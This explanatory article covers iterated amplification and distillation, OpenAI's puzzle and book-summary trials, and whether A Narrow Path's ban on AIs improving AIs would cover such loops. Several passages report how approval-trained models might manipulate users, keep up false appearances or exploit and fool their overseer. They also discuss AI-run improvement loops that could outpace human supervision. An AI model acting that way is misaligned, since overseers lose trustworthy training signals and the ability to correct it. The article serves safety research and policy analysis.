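# Iterated amplification and distillation under bans on AI-trained AI

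## How iterated amplification works and what the bans are meant to stop

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), also called iterated amplification, is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that people cannot check by themselves. It belongs to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on such work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described it in a series of essays and, in 2018, in a paper with two colleagues. The method alternates between two steps. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from many copies of the current model. In distillation, developers train a new model to produce answers of that quality quickly and without help. The new model then becomes the helper, and the cycle repeats.

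IDA is a case of AI training AI, since each model helps to train its successor. Several groups have proposed banning or restricting that practice because they fear that AI systems that improve other AI systems could advance faster than anyone can supervise. These rules seem to cover IDA, even though it has much the same purpose of keeping AI under human supervision. How far they cover it depends on the details of the training loop.

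### The missing training signal

A model learns from a training signal, which can be examples to copy, scores, or preferences between answers. In *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the method, Christiano and Dario Amodei explain where these signals come from. Sometimes a program can produce the signal, for example by scoring a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. For most practical tasks, people have to produce it, either by doing the task themselves, such as labelling photographs, or by judging the model's attempt.

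Neither approach works for some tasks. One person cannot design a complicated transit system or manage every detail of a large computer network's security. One person also cannot reliably judge somebody else's design for these tasks.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) find fault with two obvious ways around this. Developers could wait for the actual outcomes, but each new data point about a transit system's long-term health takes about ten years. Or they could train on an easier measure that usually tracks what they want, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a model under strong pressure to raise that number may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

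IDA assumes that someone who cannot do a whole task may still be able to break it into smaller parts and do the smallest ones unaided. In OpenAI's example, a person splits the task of defending a network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. The smallest parts are questions such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If this assumption holds, developers can build a training signal for the large task from human answers to the small ones.

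The assumption could be false for some of the most important work. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gives the example of problems that need a flash of insight. If a tree of people handing each other subquestions cannot reproduce that insight, the method will fall short on those problems however many rounds it runs.

### One round, step by step

A round is one amplification followed by one distillation. The overseer is the person whose judgment supplies the training signal. The amplified system is the overseer together with the copies of the current model. It acts as the teacher, and the model in training is the student.

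Suppose that the question is which of two bus plans would serve a town better, a small version of the transit example that Christiano and colleagues work through. The round goes like this:

1. The overseer does not answer straight away. She picks a smaller question that would help: which plan gets more people to the places they need to reach?
2. A copy of the current model answers that question and nothing else. The overseer reads the answer and chooses her next subquestion, perhaps what each plan would cost over ten years, and after that what could go wrong with each. A fresh copy takes each one. The copies need not run at the same time, so a later subquestion can build on an earlier answer.
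3. The overseer combines the answers. Say that the first plan is cheaper and the second runs a bus to the hospital. How much the hospital route is worth to the town is a value judgment, and she makes it. She chooses the second plan.
4. Developers store the question with her final answer, do the same for a great many other questions, and train the student to go from question to answer in a single step.

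The student never sees the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues intend the split to be used only during training, and they expect the student to find its own way to the answer, which may look nothing like the overseer's. They consider this an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces is often inefficient. It also means the student may not reason sensibly even when the teacher does.

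In the next round, copies of the student can answer the bus question in one step, so the overseer can use that question as one part of a larger one, such as how a county should spend its transport budget. Each round adds only one level of splitting, but the levels accumulate over many rounds.

The process can start with a model that answers at random and is no help to the overseer. The overseer can answer some easy questions alone, and the model learns to answer those. The overseer can then use the model's answers to easy questions to handle slightly harder ones. The amplified system does not have to be efficient either. Christiano and colleagues write that if ten copies of the model together do 10% better than one copy, they still provide something to learn from.

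The researchers expect this to work outside the laboratory mainly by analogy with human organisations, which often outperform the individuals in them even though those individuals have careers and rivalries to look after. Copies of a model should not have these distractions. The analogy is suggestive but weak evidence, and the researchers left a convincing demonstration on real tasks to later work. Their first trials used a hand-written algorithm in place of the person.

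On this account, the person contributes the goal. The standard for a good answer to the bus question exists only in how the overseer splits the question and weighs the parts, since no outside score defines it. The student has to learn that standard while it learns to answer well.

### The recursion

The whole method fits in one line:

A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n)))

Here H is the overseer and A(n) is the model after n rounds. Amplify(H, A(n)) is the amplified system, which consists of H and however many copies of A(n) she calls on. Distill is the training procedure. It produces the student, A(n+1), which serves as the helper in the next round. Descriptions differ on the starting model, A(0). Christiano and colleagues begin with an untrained model, so the first amplified system is effectively H working alone.

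Repeating the step is attractive because each round can more than triple the number of people the system matches. Suppose the overseer always asks three subquestions and each student copies its teacher perfectly. Then A(1) is as good as one person, and A(2) is as good as a person with three assistants, or four people. A(3) is as good as a person with three four-person teams, or 13 people. In general, A(n) is as good as (3ⁿ − 1)/2 people, so A(10) is as good as 29,524 people.

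Amplification alone would reach the same answers, but someone would have to run the entire tree for every question. Distillation trains a single model to give the tree's answers at ordinary speed, but without amplification it would only produce a copy of H.

Real student models copy their teachers imperfectly, so the figures describe an ideal. Hubinger uses the usual name for this ideal, HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), which is an enormous tree of people who answer questions by consulting other people. Training by imitation would reach it only with unlimited data, model capacity and time.

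The formula does not specify who or what acts as H, which matters for the bans. In a human-run loop, people do the overseer's work in every round. Because this is expensive, Christiano and colleagues recorded the overseer's decisions and trained a second model to predict them. That model, together with copies of the student, then produced the answers on which the student trained. The overseer kept supplying new examples because the answers she was reacting to changed as the student improved.

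This is a human-modelled loop, in which a model of the person does most of the overseeing and people still set the tasks and the method. In an AI-run loop, AI systems would choose the tasks or the methods, or decide when the next round begins. The same formula describes all these loops.

### Imitation and reward

Distillation can work in two ways. In what Hubinger calls imitative amplification, the student learns to reproduce the amplified system's answers. It receives the bus question together with the finished answer, and training makes that answer more probable. In approval-based amplification, the student writes its own answer, the amplified system rates it, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

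The mathematics of the reward version is short. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, uses a standard update: sample an answer X, obtain the overseer's score for it, and change the model in the direction

score(X) × ∇ log p(X)

where p(X) is the probability that the model gives to X, and ∇ (the gradient) stands for the change in the model's internal settings that raises this probability fastest. A high score therefore pushes the model strongly towards X and a low score only weakly. Over many samples the best-rated answers win out.

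William_S argued that with unlimited computing power, imitation and reward would both lead to the answer that the overseer rates highest. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai and Rohin Shah, two other writers on AI alignment, disputed the comparison because the procedure William_S called imitation searched for the top-rated answer, which already made it a kind of reward training. True imitation copies whatever answer the amplified system gives. If the overseer stopped searching early because she thought a wider search was dangerous, a student trained by imitation would stop there too, whereas one trained by reward would keep searching.

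I think the commenters had the stronger argument in this exchange, and their point matters for safety. A student that searches for answers the overseer will approve may find one that she shouldn't approve. Wei Dai worried that training, if it ran long enough, would eventually find an answer that exploits some flaw in the overseer, and then reinforce it. William_S agreed about the danger and thought the imitation version shared it, which is true if the overseer is free to run such searches herself.

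Hubinger says that approval-based training directly rewards the student for fooling the overseer. It also departs from the ideal of a tree made up only of people, because every level contains models trained to win approval.

Reward still has advantages over imitation. People often find it easier to recognise a good idea than to come up with one, so a student trained on approval might offer arguments that no person would have thought of. Imitation also works poorly when the teacher is far more capable than the student. A student that cannot forecast bus ridership may learn to produce confident figures in the style of a teacher that can. Imitation is easier to reason about, but Christiano, who invented the scheme, mostly had reinforcement learning in mind. In a comment on the post by William_S, he wrote that he usually mentions it as the intended way to distil. The two methods also differ in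 whether a student can surpass the system that taught it, because imitation pulls the student towards the teacher's level and training on approval does not.

### Why the loop is supposed to be safe

The best-known short statement of the safety argument is Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary of Christiano's scheme. A system is aligned, in the sense that matters here, if it is trying to do what its overseer wants. The argument rests on two claims:

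- Amplification preserves alignment. If A(n) is aligned, then an overseer can call on many copies of it without the combination starting to pursue something that she does not want.
- Distillation preserves alignment. If the amplified system is aligned, then developers can train a faster model to behave as it would, without adding new aims or losing anything important that the overseer values.

Together, the claims give a proof by induction, in which each case implies the next. The first model imitates a trustworthy person. The amplification claim implies that the person working with many copies of the model is trustworthy, and the distillation claim implies that the student is too. The student then becomes the helper, and the same reasoning applies to every later round.

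Cotra hoped that each copy would keep acting as a human assistant would, and that narrow training methods such as imitation would introduce no new behaviour. She called these properties necessary but probably not sufficient, and described IDA as a template whose two procedures nobody had yet fully specified. She also wrote that IDA's capability depends on at least some people being able to keep improving their results by delegating, with no upper limit. If they can't, IDA stalls at some level of capability, but it doesn't necessarily become dangerous.

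Both safety claims have to hold almost perfectly because the argument applies them in every round. If each round had an independent 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through fifty rounds would be about 60%. The claim about distillation is harder to defend for reward training than for imitation, for the reasons Hubinger gives.

### What the bans aim to prevent

The people who propose bans on AI-trained AI want to stop a different loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes how progress might accelerate once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems. In the classic scenario, AI writes better AI software, which produces a more capable AI that can write even better software. Software here includes training algorithms and the improvements developers make to a model after its main training.

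The worry about supervision is largely about time. People supervise AI development partly in the gaps between models, when they can test what they have built and decide whether to continue. If AI systems do the research and start the next generation themselves, those gaps could disappear, and a fault in one generation could pass to its successors before anyone found it.

In a 2023 survey cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, 53% of machine learning researchers thought it at least 50% likely that such a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The survey is now three years old, and opinions about something that has never happened are weak evidence of how likely it is, but they do show that the concern extends well beyond campaigners. The institute argues that the outcome depends on what companies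 do, and becomes far more likely if they automate AI research.

A broad ban is meant to stop the loop at its most visible step by forbidding the use of AI systems to improve or train other AI systems for any purpose. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for preventing artificial superintelligence, includes "No AIs improving other AIs" among its safety conditions. As of October 2026, no government appears to have enacted such a ban.

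On its face, IDA fits that description closely. Copies of A(n) supply much of the content of the answers that A(n+1) learns from. A(n+1) is meant to be more capable than A(n), and the step is then repeated with the stronger model. A developer could not comply by removing the AI from the training, because the overseer needs the previous model's help to judge work that would otherwise be beyond her. Without that help, A(n+1) would have only an unaided person to learn from, which is the problem IDA was designed to solve.

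In the scenario that Forethought describes, AI systems improve the methods of AI development, whereas in IDA, as Christiano and colleagues laid it out, people fix the method in advance and the models contribute only answers. This difference is clear in a human-run loop, which can go no faster than the people in it. It is less clear in a human-modelled loop, where rounds can follow one another at computer speed, and it may disappear in an AI-run loop. A rule based only on whether one AI helped to train another treats all of these cases the same way.

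## OpenAI's trials on algorithms and on book summaries

OpenAI tested these ideas on small mathematical puzzles in 2018 and on summaries of whole books in 2021. Neither trial used the complete method. In the puzzle trial, the researchers ran the full loop of amplification and distillation, but with a script in place of the person. People took part in the book trial, but the researchers never trained a model to summarize a whole book in one step.

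### Five puzzles

Christiano and colleagues chose five puzzles that an ordinary computer program can solve, but withheld the solutions from the model. Each puzzle had a set of facts and some questions about them. In one, the facts were the one-way links between 64 points, and the model had to find the shortest distance from one point to another. In another, a chain of definitions linked 64 variables, and the model had to work out the value of one. In the other three, the model had to find the label of the group that a point belongs to, the sum of the table entries that match a pattern, and the position that an item reaches after many repeats of the same shuffle.

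A hand-written script served as the overseer. It could split a question, combine the answers and look up single facts, but it never had access to all the facts at once. If the answers were inconsistent, it returned a question mark instead of a guess. The script could in principle have solved the puzzles alone by splitting every question down to single facts, but this would have been very inefficient. It was therefore much like a person who knows how to break up a large task but cannot do all of it.

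OpenAI gave two reasons for starting this way. Tasks that are really beyond people were too hard for a prototype, and involving people would have added complications. The company planned to bring people in later.

### One puzzle through a round

The shuffle puzzle is the easiest to follow. Take eight positions instead of 64, and suppose that one shuffle moves the item at position 1 to position 4, and likewise 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 6, and 6 back to 1. Where does an item that starts at position 1 end up after six shuffles? The script's rule is to halve the number of shuffles:

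1. The script asks where an item at position 1 goes after three shuffles. A copy of the current model answers 2.
2. The script asks where an item at position 2 goes after three shuffles. Another copy answers 3.
3. The script gives 3 as the answer to the original question. For seven shuffles it would have looked up one more move and answered 6.
4. The student trains on the original question and the answer, without the steps in between.

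The script can answer questions about two or three shuffles without the student because it can look up each move, so learning starts there. Once the student can answer questions about six shuffles directly, for example, the script can use it to answer questions about twelve or thirteen. Learning therefore moves up through 4 to 7 shuffles, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31, and 32 to 63.

Each level needs two correct answers from the level below, so errors compound. If the student is right 99% of the time about two or three shuffles, and there are no other sources of error, the amplified system would be right about 98% of the time on 4 to 7 shuffles, but only about 85% of the time on 32 to 63. The student therefore has to be close to perfect on easy questions before the amplified system's answers to hard ones are worth training on.

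Christiano and colleagues measured this pattern during training. At each level, the amplified system scored slightly lower than the student did one level down. The student always scored lower than the amplified system teaching it, which they attributed to the student being trained to imitate. The shuffle puzzle therefore satisfied what can be called the ceiling condition, which requires that a student be no more capable than the amplified system that trained it.

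### Four processes at once

The trial ran four processes in parallel: the script answered questions, the predictor (the model that imitates the overseer) trained on the script's decisions, the predictor answered many more questions itself, and the student trained on those answers. The one-line formula for IDA suggests instead that developers finish one model before starting the next.

The student's training target therefore kept changing as the student improved. To keep training stable, the copies that helped were an average of the student's recent versions. The puzzles started at size 8, and the training program made them larger, up to size 64, whenever the student got at least 85% of its training answers right. Nobody had to approve these increases, but the researchers had set the threshold in advance.

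For comparison, the researchers also trained models in the usual way, on correct answers. This took tens of millions of examples per puzzle. IDA reached similar performance without any correct answers to whole questions, and it needed far fewer calls to the script:

| Puzzle | Calls to the script |
|---|---|
| Chain of definitions | 6,000 |
| Repeated shuffle | 7,000 |
| Sum over a pattern | 10,000 |
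| Label of a group | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 |

IDA needed slightly more training steps. It also needed about twice as much computation per question, because the predictor and the student each had to run three to ten times to produce one answer.

The method saved the overseer's time, but the student still needed a lot of practice, which the predictor supplied. The batch sizes in the paper imply that the student saw at least four million different answers per puzzle, compared with at most 24,000 calls to the script. If a person had done the script's job, well under 1% of the training answers would have come directly from that person.

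The algorithms trial is good evidence that a model can train stably towards a moving target with no outside score, but not that the method works on real tasks. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their results did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world problems, or whether a model could learn to imitate them doing so. They expected that imitating a person might take a high-quality language model and many more examples. The trial also could not seriously test the safety argument. The script's rules for splitting were correct by design, so there was no human judgment for the student to distort or exploit.

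### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used people as the overseers. The task was to summarise whole books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. A person needs more than 12 hours to read such a book and another hour to write the summary, so collecting examples or ratings for whole books is very expensive. The researchers estimated that the labelling time needed for 100,000 pieces of feedback on smaller tasks would have covered at most 2,000 books.

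A program divided the work by a fixed rule. It first cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, summarised each passage, using its summaries of the preceding passages as context. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the same model summarised each group. This left about 20 summaries, each covering roughly a chapter or two. The program joined up to eight of those at a time for the model to summarise again, and usually two such steps produced a single summary of the book.

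Wu and colleagues' human labellers wrote summaries for the model to imitate and chose the better summary from pairs the model had written. At the upper levels of the tree, they worked from summaries that a model had already written. This is the amplification step, because the lower-level summaries let a labeller judge the summary of a long stretch of a book in minutes.

The project used both kinds of distillation. The model first learned to imitate the labellers' summaries. The researchers then trained a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two summaries a labeller would prefer, and used its scores for reinforcement learning. At least on this task, there were strong practical reasons to use a reward model. In a test on single passages, training on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons worked clearly better than training on 20,000 written summaries. Each comparison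 also took under two minutes, while reading a passage and writing a summary took six and a half.

### How good the summaries were

For the final test, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, all too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. The average human summary received about a 6, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% received a 5, but most of the model's summaries were much worse than the average human one. They often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency.

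Mistakes accumulated as the model combined summaries into higher-level ones, as they did in the shuffle puzzle. Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand, and the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage. The labeller at the next level could not have caught this, because Wu and colleagues told labellers to judge each summary only against the text in front of them. The researchers would have preferred to let people go back to the book and use the model's summaries as an aid, but GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the change would have complicated the software and the labellers' work.

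More training at the upper levels did not help either. Models trained only on the opening passages of each book and the first summary combining them did about as well as models trained on the whole tree. The last large model to train on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers could not explain this and did not rule out a bug. They found that labellers agreed less often when the summaries they were working from were less coherent, so the training signal became worse at higher levels.

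That finding is a problem for IDA, which depends on the signal staying good as tasks get larger. But it comes from a single project with a model that is now six years old, and better summaries at the bottom of the tree would probably have made labelling at the top more reliable. The researchers saw some evidence of this effect, since extra training on passages generally led to better-rated summaries one level up.

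The trial left out the distillation step of IDA. Wu and colleagues pointed out that distillation could be used to train a model to go straight from a book to its summary, but they did not do this. It would have required a model that could read a whole book at once, and it would have saved little computation, since most of it goes into summarizing the passages. Keeping the tree also let readers trace a claim they doubted in the final summary back through the levels to the original text, which they could not do with a distilled model that gave only the summary.

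### Who does what in each loop

The two trials make it easier to tell the three versions of the loop apart. The differences come down to who does three jobs:

| Version | Who sets the tasks and method | Who produces the training signal | Who starts the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run loop | People | People, helped by the current model | People |
| Human-modelled loop | People | A model that imitates people, helped by the current model | People, or a fixed rule they wrote |
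| AI-run loop | AI systems or people | AI systems, sometimes with automatic checks or human examples | AI systems or people |

A loop counts as AI-run only if AI systems do at least one of the jobs in the second and fourth columns.

The book trial comes closest to a human-run loop. People wrote or compared summaries at every level, and the researchers moved training up the tree when they thought the model was good enough at the lower levels. But during reinforcement learning the reward model scored the attempts, up to 200,000 of them in a run. The loop was therefore human-run with a modelled part, and a rule that treats human-run loops differently would have to say how much modelling is allowed.

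The puzzle trial has the structure of a human-modelled loop, with a script in place of the person whom the predictor would normally imitate, and it had no human bottleneck. It was not an AI-run loop, because the puzzles got harder at an 85% threshold set in a line of code that people had written and could read. An AI system that weighed the evidence and decided to move on would be different, since people could not know in advance what it would decide.

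Neither trial was an AI-run loop, but AI systems now do some of the jobs that would make a loop AI-run. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, describes PostTrainBench, a test that gives an AI agent a small language model and ten hours on one chip to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. The agent builds the whole training process, including choosing the data, training methods and experiments. People still pick the model and the benchmark, and they forbid the agent to train on the test questions or change the scoring. PostTrainBench isn't a version of IDA, because nobody splits up questions and the trained model doesn't help with the next round. But an agent that can do this work could take over the jobs in the second column of the table, and a developer could add it to IDA without changing the formula.

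### What became of the programme

After the book trial, OpenAI described its aim more broadly as finding better ways to help people evaluate what models do. No later trial appears to have tested the full original design, with people splitting up real tasks. Parts of the method have had more success on their own. Distillation is now routine, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as widely used in the later training stages of this year's leading models. A ban on AI-trained AI would therefore affect much more than IDA.

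Recent work also combines splitting and distilling. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model learns to break a question into subquestions, and a second model uses them as hints on questions it would otherwise get wrong. The second model then trains to produce the solution from the question alone, since it will have no hints when it is tested. This is very close to a round of IDA, except that the questions have known answers, so a program can check the results. The method makes training on checkable questions more effective, but it does not supply a training signal for tasks that nobody can check, which are the tasks IDA was originally meant for.

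The company Deep Cogito has taken up the name as well as the method. In Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), it announced a set of open language models trained with "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". Its amplification step gives the model more computation, for example to reason at length, to check its answers, or to try several and compare them. The distillation step then trains the model to reach the better answer with less work. In the notation used earlier, this is roughly

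A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(A(n)))

Deep Cogito's method has no overseer, H, who supplied the goal in the 2018 design. Deep Cogito presents this as an advantage, calling its strategy "not upper bounded by overseer intelligence". It also says that it uses the method in all subjects, including those where no program can check an answer. This leaves open what makes one answer better than another in those subjects.

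Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the method to a model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Citing its own figures, the company reported that this model matched a leading open model from DeepSeek with reasoning that was 60% shorter, and that training all eight of its models had cost less than $3.5 million. The comparison is between finished models, so it does not separate the effect of the loop from the effects of the data and the other training. The cost includes some data from people, but the company describes no person overseeing the rounds. It calls the work both an alignment strategy and a proof of concept for AI systems improving themselves, and its stated goal is superintelligence. Exempting IDA by name could allow the kind of self-improvement that the bans are meant to stop.

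Other recent projects share only part of the idea. *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline that trains a model on five million examples produced by a larger DeepSeek model. The teacher is a separate, stronger system, and the student does not later help it. In *EnsemW2S* (2025), several weak models combine their predictions to train a stronger one. The combination serves as an amplified overseer, but the method does not split the question into smaller ones.

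A training loop without an overseer also does not necessarily lead to runaway improvement. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model wrote short programs for transforming text, an exact checker tested them, and the model trained on the results with no stronger teacher. The model improved from round to round, but the gains did not accelerate. Given many attempts at each problem, the original model outperformed the trained one in every run. Training had made rare solutions more common but had not produced any that the original model could not find. The experiment covers one small, artificial programming language, so it is weak evidence about loops in which AI systems also choose the tasks and methods.

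## A Narrow Path and its rule against AIs improving AIs

Applying a ban to these loops requires defining what counts as AI improving AI. ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, attempted this in *A Narrow Path*, which its founder and director, Andrea Miotti, posted with two co-authors on 7 October 2024. The plan aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people across a general range of tasks) for at least 20 years.

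*A Narrow Path* proposes three phases. In Phase 0, countries would pass laws and set up institutions to prevent the development of AI that people cannot control. Phase 1 would add international institutions, so that rivalry between countries does not undo those laws. Phase 2 would develop the science needed for powerful AI under human control. "No AIs improving other AIs" is one of four safety conditions that the Phase 0 laws would enforce. The other three would rule out AIs that can break out of their environment, "unbounded" AIs (whose abilities the developer cannot predict), and AIs that are superhuman at general tasks.

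### What the rule is for

In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview from the same month, Miotti called this condition necessary because a developer who can use AI to improve AI can easily get past the other limits a government has set. He considers computing power the best available stand-in for a model's ability, but he pointed out that better methods have produced large gains without more of it. If AI systems discovered such methods quickly, a cap on computing power would soon stop working.

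He also argued that people barely understand current models, so they could not keep up with models that improve one another at machine speed. According to a critic who replied to the plan, it aims to keep these feedback loops "slow and supervisable".

Miotti wanted a legal prohibition because he did not trust voluntary restraint. He said that everyone has a reason to avoid extinction, but that competition, accidents and rogue actors can still cause it, so governments have to make the conditions compulsory. He described AI's part in AI development as a spectrum and expected courts to settle the edge cases.

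### Found systems and major roles

A Narrow Path coined the term "found systems" to keep the rule narrow. A found system is one that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing it by hand. When a company trains a language model, for example, a program adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's predictions, and nobody chooses the individual numbers. Miotti said that such systems are grown more than designed, which makes it hard to know in advance what they can do.

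The rule covers found systems that improve other found systems. It does not apply when people improve an AI themselves, or when they use handwritten code to optimise other handwritten code.

For the rule to apply, the found system that does the improving must also contribute enough. The policy, as the critic quotes it, bars AIs from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". The critic repeats the plan's examples of typos, trivial functions and a model that trains itself. The other examples below come from the interview with Miotti.

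| Example | Under the rule |
|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, corrects typos | Allowed |
| An AI writes trivial functions | Allowed |
| An AI transcribes a meeting about AI development | Allowed |
| An AI helps to design computer chips | Allowed |
| A researcher uses a language model to write code that improves the company's AI | Depends on how much it helps |
| GPT-4 considerably helps to develop GPT-5 | Forbidden |
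| A language model trains itself by optimising its parameters | Forbidden |

The exemption for chip design is surprising, because better chips speed up the training of every later model. It suggests that the authors care about how directly one AI improves another, as well as how fast AI advances overall.

When the interviewer raised the case of the researcher, Miotti did not give a firm answer. He noted that Anthropic and OpenAI already said they used their models to speed up their engineers. He thought the danger grows as people delegate more of this work to machines they do not understand. He said companies should have procedures to prevent full recursive self-improvement and should teach employees that it is dangerous.

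### The rule applied to IDA

None of these examples involves an overseer who trains a model with help from its predecessor, so applying the rule to IDA takes some interpretation. The definition of a found system is easy to apply, since every trained model in the loop qualifies, including the student, the copies that help the overseer, and any model that stands in for her. The definition depends on how developers obtained a system, not on its size or ability, so even the small models that learned OpenAI's puzzles are found systems.

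The first round may fall outside the rule if it starts, as in the 2018 design, with an untrained model that gives the overseer no help. A(1) then learns only from a person's answers, so a person is improving an AI, which the rule allows. From the second round on, A(1) helps teach A(2), so one found system is improving another. If a developer starts with a trained language model as the helper, the first round loses this exception because a found system is already helping.

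It is harder to say whether the helpers' role is "major". One test is how much of the teacher's ability comes from them. In the idealised example with three subquestions each time, A(2)'s teacher has four people's worth of ability, and copies of A(1) supply three of the four. By A(10), the helpers supply 29,523 of 29,524. Their share has to grow for the method to work as intended. By this test, their role is major from the second round.

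"Research or development" could be read more narrowly to mean designing experiments, choosing training methods and writing code. People do all of these in IDA as Christiano and colleagues described it. On this reading, a model that only answers subquestions supplies training material but takes no part in the research.

Miotti's remarks about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) give the narrow reading some support. When he spoke, RLHF was the dominant way to make chatbots helpful. It commonly uses a reward model, like the one in the book trial, to score the chatbot's answers. A reward model is a found system, so a literal reading of the rule would seem to forbid this kind of training too. But Miotti objected to RLHF because it reveals little about what happens inside a model, not because it uses one AI to train another. He listed AIs improving other AIs as a separate problem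 that RLHF fails to address, so he does not seem to have had reward models in mind.

The two readings give different results for the three versions of the loop:

| Version | If supplying training material counts | If only research work counts |
|---|---|---|
| Human-run loop | Forbidden from the second round | Allowed |
| Human-modelled loop | Forbidden from the second round | Allowed |
| AI-run loop | Forbidden | Forbidden where AI systems choose the methods |

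The broad reading fits the purpose of A Narrow Path better. Under the narrow reading, a company could have GPT-4 write all the training material for GPT-5 and still claim that GPT-4 had no part in the research, though most people would call that considerable help. The example of a language model that trains itself also supports the broad reading, since a model can learn from its own answers without doing anything that resembles research.

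A rule that broad would forbid Deep Cogito's method, which has no overseer, regardless of what the company calls it. But it would also forbid OpenAI's trial on small puzzles. The definition of a found system does not distinguish between the two cases, because in both, found systems improve found systems.

### Whether a human overseer changes the result

Defenders of a human-run loop could argue that the overseer is the one improving the student and the current model is only her tool. Miotti's point about delegation supports this argument, since a human-run loop delegates less than the other two versions. It also runs at a human pace, which helps keep the process "slow and supervisable".

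However, the quoted wording of the policy contains no exception for human involvement. Miotti's clear case of what he wanted to prevent was GPT-4 considerably helping to develop GPT-5, and OpenAI's staff would still have been running that project. The rule depends on how much the AI contributes, and an overseer who relies on thousands of helpers' worth of work would struggle to argue that they contributed little.

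A slow loop can also improve an AI a great deal, since ten rounds give the same result whether they take a week or ten years. Keeping a person in the loop therefore addresses A Narrow Path's concern about speed better than its concern about developers getting past other limits.

Other proposals give human involvement more weight. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a red line that international scientists suggested in 2024, under which no AI system should improve itself or others "without explicit human approval and assistance". A human-run loop appears to satisfy this, because people start every round and help produce the training signal. A human-modelled loop is harder to classify, because a model does most of the overseeing and the paper warns that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

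Forbidding even human-run loops has a drawback for A Narrow Path's own programme. Miotti said that people urgently need a technical way to control advanced AI, and he doubted that RLHF would work for superintelligence. IDA is one attempt to improve on RLHF. Yet he might reject it for the reason he gave against RLHF, since developers cannot tell from good behaviour in training how the student reached its answers or what it will do elsewhere.

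### Too strict or too weak

A critic raised the main objection to the rule in the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*. The critic accepted at least two of the other three safety conditions as reasonable but thought this one did not belong in a safety plan. The critic argued that wherever regulators draw the line between major and minor help, the rule will be either far too restrictive to implement or far too weak to be useful.

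One example is code that searches for the best settings for a training run. The critic considers this a trivial function that the rule should allow, but a regulator might disagree because the code's whole purpose is to improve a model. Another example is a programmer who has an AI draft a function and then edits it. She could have written it herself more slowly, and it is unclear how much time the AI has to save before its help becomes major.

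IDA has the same difficulty. In an early round, the overseer could answer the subquestions about the bus plans herself in an afternoon. In a late round, doing the helpers' work herself might take several lifetimes. The helpers do the same kind of job in both rounds, and no single round marks the point where minor help becomes major. A regulator could set a threshold, such as the number of hours the helpers save, but developers would then have a reason to dispute the measurements.

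The critic expected AI companies to push against the rule as hard as they could, because it would interfere with research, their main business. The critic also questioned the rule's benefits. The likelihood of an accidental explosion in capabilities is disputed, and the critic thought other measures would work better against malicious developers. The critic instead proposed a cheaper plan built around control evaluations, which test whether developers can keep a system in check.

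The objection about the boundary is stronger than the one about benefits, since governments often regulate risks whose size experts dispute. A vague boundary doesn't make a rule useless, though. Courts apply words like "major" in other areas of law, and Miotti was counting on that. But court cases can take years, and *A Narrow Path* proposes this rule because AI development might move too fast for people to follow.

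In reply, the plan's authors asked whether the critic still found the condition too onerous after reading the Phase 0 policy that enforces it. They had defined "found systems" so that the rule would cover only a very small part of AI activity and leave most harmless software alone. The critic answered that ChatGPT also runs on numbers found by optimisation, so the term would cover nearly all useful AI systems. On that interpretation, the critic considered the rule "still fairly onerous".

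The critic was right that nearly all leading AI systems are found systems, but the rule restricts only their use to improve other AIs. Most of what the public does with AI, such as asking ChatGPT to plan a holiday, is therefore still allowed. The definition exempts much less of what AI companies do, because both the models that help with development and the models being developed are usually found systems. It also doesn't answer the critic's original question of how much help is too much, because it only determines which systems the rule covers. For IDA, the definition doesn't narrow the rule at all after the first round.

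Enforcement would also be difficult. Another commenter wrote that regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily block improvements in algorithms. Inspectors would have trouble spotting IDA because a copy of the current model answering an overseer's subquestion looks much like one answering a customer. They could see that a company was training a new model, but they would need the company's records to learn who or what produced the training answers.

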